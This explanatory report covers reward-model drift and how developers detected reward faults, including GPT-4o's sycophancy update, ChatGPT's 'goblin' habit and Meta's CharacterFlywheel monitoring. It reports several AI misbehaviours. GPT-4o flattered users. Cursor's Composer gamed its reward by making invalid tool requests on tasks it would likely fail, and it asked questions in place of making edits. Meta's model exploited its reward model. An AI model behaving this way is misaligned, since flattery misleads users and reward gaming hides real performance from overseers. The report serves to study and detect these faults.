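The researchers also used DIAL to transfer preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. For legal questions in Korean, it rose from 60% to 68%, close to the 69% that a reward model reached with labelled Korean data. However, the test data were machine translations of English Reddit posts that kept the original preferences. The experiment therefore shows that DIAL can handle a change of language, but it doesn't show whether DIAL can predict what Koreans prefer. On a harder task, moving from short arguments to full student essays, the rank correlation with human scores rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, compared with 0.86 from training on scored essays.

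Their proof has a similar limit. It shows that

error on new text ≤ error on old text + (K / 2) × distance between old and new text

where K measures how sharply the reward score can change between similar texts. This holds only if the same true preferences apply to both sets. If raters' judgement has changed as well, DIAL will apply their old preferences to the new responses, and it may do so very effectively.

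Adaptation can also match the wrong features. Wu and Choudhury give the example of a reward model that learns to pick the vegetable out of a list of fruit, and then has to pick the fruit out of a list of vegetables. The model could make the two sets look alike and still learn the rule "not fruit", which gives the wrong answer on the new list. They recommend more varied new data to make such shortcuts harder. A small set of new human choices would show whether the adaptation had worked.

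### Learning what is distinctive about a country

The regional accuracy figures reported earlier came from tests of Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO). This method uses a global reward model to decide which of a country's choices to train on. Oh and colleagues first filter out choices that the global model already predicts. They then give each remaining choice the weight

w = min(1, e^((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β))

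where r is the global model's score and β controls how sharply the weight falls. With β at 1, a choice has full weight if the global model agrees with it, 0.37 if that model scores the chosen response one point lower than the rejected one, and 0.05 if it scores it three points lower. The filter selects disagreements with the global model, and the weighting reduces the effect of the largest ones.

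The table shows average accuracy across seven countries in PRISM, starting from two different reward models.

| Training on each country's choices | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All choices, equally weighted | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

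Filtering alone made the new model much worse. Almost every remaining example contradicted the global model, so the new model probably learned to reverse judgements that people in the country shared. With OpenAssistant, the full method was only 1.3 points better on average than ordinary training, even after tuning, and with Tülu 3 it was worse. Without tuning, it raised OpenAssistant's accuracy in Mexico from 60.9% to 67.7% but slightly lowered it in New Zealand. The researchers appear to have compared settings on the same test data, so the tuned results may overstate how well the method works.

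On the survey questions in GlobalOpinionQA, the average similarity between the model's scores and people's answers rose from 83.0% to 89.7%. This average covers only four countries, which the researchers chose because SCPO had done best there in the PRISM tests. The score for Australia fell slightly.

Reducing the weight of extreme disagreements makes sense because some of the responses involved contained stray computer code or inappropriate language. But a strong disagreement may also reflect a real regional difference. On choices that contradicted the global model, the OpenAssistant version with weighting alone was right 18% of the time, compared with 27% after ordinary training on the country's data. If a company treats its raters as representatives of their country, the weighting would therefore suppress some of the views it had asked for. If the global model is out of date, SCPO may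 also cause a worldwide change in taste to be mistaken for a national one.

The training and test conversations were in English, even for countries where most people use another language. Oh and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to Spanish in Chile and Mexico or Hebrew in Israel, so a developer would need judgements in those languages before relying on the method there.

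## How were such problems found in ChatGPT?

Some of these remedies help only if the developer knows something has gone wrong. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two faults that it traced to ChatGPT's reward signals. In April 2025, an update made the chatbot flatter its users. Later that year, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and other creatures increasingly often, and OpenAI took months to find the cause.

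| | Flattery | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, added to existing rewards | A reward for the "Nerdy" personality |
| First warning | The new version felt "slightly off" | ChatGPT seemed overfamiliar |
| Who noticed | Expert testers before release, users after it | Users and a safety researcher |
| Delay | Two days from full release to the first fix | About four months from the first measurement to the cause |
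| Action | A new system prompt, then a return to the previous version | OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered its training data |
| What a feedback monitor could have shown | Whether users' ratings favoured praise | Higher rewards for answers that mention creatures |

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like a response. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the 25 April update included a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

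As an invented example, suppose the combined reward scores a flattering reply one point below an honest one, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.4 points. Any single change leaves the honest reply 0.6 points ahead, so testing each change separately would not reveal a problem. With all three changes, the flattering reply is 0.2 points ahead, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

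OpenAI has not published the real weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fault came from the thumbs data. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account more cautiously describes user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift.

### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time.

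OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users. It compared their thumbs ratings, their choices between responses and how much they used ChatGPT with the same measures for users on the existing version. All three measure whether people like the chatbot, and the thumbs ratings were also part of the training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will therefore do well in both training and the A/B test. Testing a reward model on held-out choices from the raters who trained it has the same weakness.

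In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report, citing four employees, that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users.

The accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the testers had identified the problem before release, and OpenAI's managers had a specific concern to weigh against the A/B results. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong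 decision.

### Two days, or more than a month?

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

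The previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, but the company kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI acted roughly a month or more after those emails, and it removed only the latest increase in flattery. Comparing HH with GG would have measured only that increase, so OpenAI also needed an older version as a fixed baseline.

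### What could the feedback have shown?

A drift alarm on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might never have gone off, because users may have liked agreeable answers just as much in January as in April. The change was in how much their ratings influenced training. After the release, an increase in thumbs-up ratings would have looked like an improvement.

An audit could have been more useful. Before training on the ratings, OpenAI could have checked whether responses with a thumbs-up contained praise more often than those with a thumbs-down. It could also have given every version of the model the same bad business ideas and counted how many each version endorsed. This kind of test was feasible because Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

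Slicing would have been harder, because the group at greatest risk may be very small. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. A change in such a small group's ratings would barely affect the total, as with the 2% of exploitable users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

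Usage figures could be misleading too. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more. But a test that treats daily use as success would count these people among its best results.

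### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, introduce an optional early trial for users and announce even subtle updates. It said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

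By August 2025, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy offline and in live conversations. In its safety report, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, GPT-5 scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of conversations, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are OpenAI's own preliminary figures, but unlike thumbs ratings, they measure sycophancy directly.

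Test conversations have to stay up to date as well. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a later safety report, that its tests for forbidden content, which are based on real conversations, are imperfect because of "temporal drifts" in what users send and in its own processing. It adds that such tests could still predict very large increases in violations from a new model in earlier research. Smaller changes may be harder to predict.

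In its first account of the flattery, OpenAI also promised a choice of default personalities, because no single default could suit 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context". The account included no figures by country. Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT later offered, led to the second incident.

### The first goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users had noticed mentions of the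 creatures for at least a year before OpenAI's explanation, and OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

ChatGPT produces more than enough text for OpenAI to detect such a change automatically. Suppose "goblin" appeared in 1 of every 10,000 responses and rose by 175%, to 2.75 per 10,000. OpenAI would need about 96,000 responses from each version to detect the rise reliably. Testing 50,000 words at once with a Bonferroni correction would raise that to about 400,000, still a small number for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of weekly users. It is harder to decide which changes matter, because a new version will use many words more or less often than the old one. In November, OpenAI had identified "goblin" but had no reason to think a faulty reward was behind the increase.

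### What slicing revealed

References to creatures increased again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and some users complained that "goblin" appeared in almost every conversation. OpenAI investigated again and found that the Nerdy personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The table applies these shares to an invented total of a million responses with 1,000 mentions.

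| | Nerdy | All other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 25,000 | 975,000 |
| Mentions of "goblin" | 667 | 333 |
| Mentions per 1,000 responses | 26.7 | 0.34 |

Mentions were about 78 times as frequent in responses from the Nerdy personality as elsewhere, a ratio that does not depend on the total. The overall rate of one mention per 1,000 responses describes neither group well. Splitting the data by personality gave OpenAI a specific place to look. It also made a general internet trend an unlikely cause, since a trend should have affected all the personalities more evenly.

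Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which could have produced some of the goblins without any further training, so the split did not prove that a reward was at fault. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the responses with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

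OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with higher scores in 16. If the reward had no preference and the 21 datasets were independent, answers mentioning creatures would score higher in at least 16 of them about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI also doesn't report how much higher the scores were, so readers can't judge how strongly training encouraged each mention of a goblin.

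The company does not attribute the reward to drifting human raters or say whether people or an AI model supplied the judgements behind it. Anchor items shown to raters might have revealed nothing unusual. Using the reward to score matching answers with and without creatures could have revealed the fault before training, but someone would first have had to suspect that creatures mattered or use a method that finds such features automatically.

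### How the habit outlived its cause

OpenAI applied the faulty reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit had spread, it tracked how often the model used the word with and without that prompt during training. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt tripled from 10 to 30 per 1,000 responses, mentions without it might triple from 0.1 to 0.3. The second increase would be easy to overlook because the word would still be rare without the prompt.

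OpenAI believes that it then reinforced the habit by using its models' responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some highly rewarded responses mentioned creatures, and models trained on such examples became more likely to mention creatures themselves. OpenAI searched the examples used for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so deleting every example that mentioned an animal would have removed good ones too.

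Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March reduced mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. A monitor that tracked only Nerdy responses would have missed this increase because it would have had no data left to measure.

OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of training data, but too late for GPT-5.5. When employees noticed the goblins while testing that model in Codex, the company added an instruction to the prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Such an instruction can suppress a habit in one product without removing it from the model.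 On 5 May, six days after OpenAI's explanation, TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) gave new examples from ChatGPT, including a "file-format goblin wearing a necktie". The writer had added a ban on goblins to his own settings.

### What other developers have disclosed

Meta found a similar verbal habit when it trained a chatbot on Love reactions. Han and colleagues report that the version that gave these reactions the most weight used "bye" in 2.8% of responses, compared with 0.72% for the baseline. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. The habit came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a Love reaction. The researchers found it by reading responses, which they warn doesn't scale.

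Their reward model had accurately predicted how many Love reactions earlier versions would receive, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions. They suggest using its score to block releases that would make users less happy, alongside separate checks on helpfulness and safety. Those checks are essential because the version with the most goodbyes also received the most Love reactions and would have passed a test based on this score alone.

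Cursor has described two faults in Composer, its coding model. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Jackson and colleagues explain that Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor now counts those requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that the rate of edits was falling.

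Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they have work to finish and will object. This is plausible for programmers whose code doesn't run, but much less so for people who enjoy being flattered, as the GPT-4o A/B test showed.

### Signs of drift at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public record of feedback monitoring. It covers 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers repeatedly collected new comparisons and retrained their reward model. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on conversations that annotators read and judged afterwards. The columns are batches of data from late 2024.

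| Reward model trained on data up to | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was right on more than 70% of comparisons in batches it had trained on, but on only 56–62% in later batches. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, accuracy on later batches was 50–55%, close to guessing. A reward model only a month or two old could therefore be unreliable on new comparisons.

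Training on newer choices did not reduce accuracy on the older ones, so raters had probably not reversed their standards. Changes in the conversations or responses are a more likely explanation, although the reward model might also have learned to treat the batches differently. Nie and colleagues attribute the lack of conflict between batches to the consistent instructions they gave raters.

The same project shows how a disagreement between two monitors can serve as a warning. Before each release, Meta calculated a win rate, which is how often its reward models scored the new version above the old one. For version 12, the win rate was 70.7% on users' conversations but 43.7% on internal ones. In the live test, how regularly people used the characters barely changed, and active users used them 2.9% less. Emoji use had also jumped. Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates, or a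 win rate above 65%, as a sign that training has exploited the reward model, though the 65% limit is based largely on this one failure.

These checks might not have caught the GPT-4o problem. Meta aimed to increase engagement, and Nie and colleagues do not list sycophancy among the main response metrics. They count a rise in positive sentiment from about 45% to 60% of responses as an improvement.

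### Disclosures about language, region and modality

Meta also found that the chatbot often replied to Hindi users in English or added translations they hadn't requested. The reward model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts. Meta collected new preference pairs to correct the reward model and built training examples from failures in live conversations. On a deliberately difficult test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations from 64.4% to 1.1%. The reward model clearly failed one group of users, but the fault concerned language rather than regional taste, and Nie and colleagues don't describe it as a change over time.

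Evidence about ChatGPT in Chinese is weaker. According to Futurism's *Don't Fall*, Wired reported that the chatbot overuses a phrase meaning "I will catch you steadily". One hypothesis, which comes from a journalist rather than an OpenAI audit, is that annotators favour familiar wording and training then makes the chatbot repeat it too often.

None of these disclosures describes a regional preference that changed over time, or drift in image, speech or video feedback. Meta added image generation to its characters and kept only annotations where several reviewers agreed that the picture suited the conversation and that its prompt captured the context. Like discarding close comparisons, this could remove the cases on which regions disagree.
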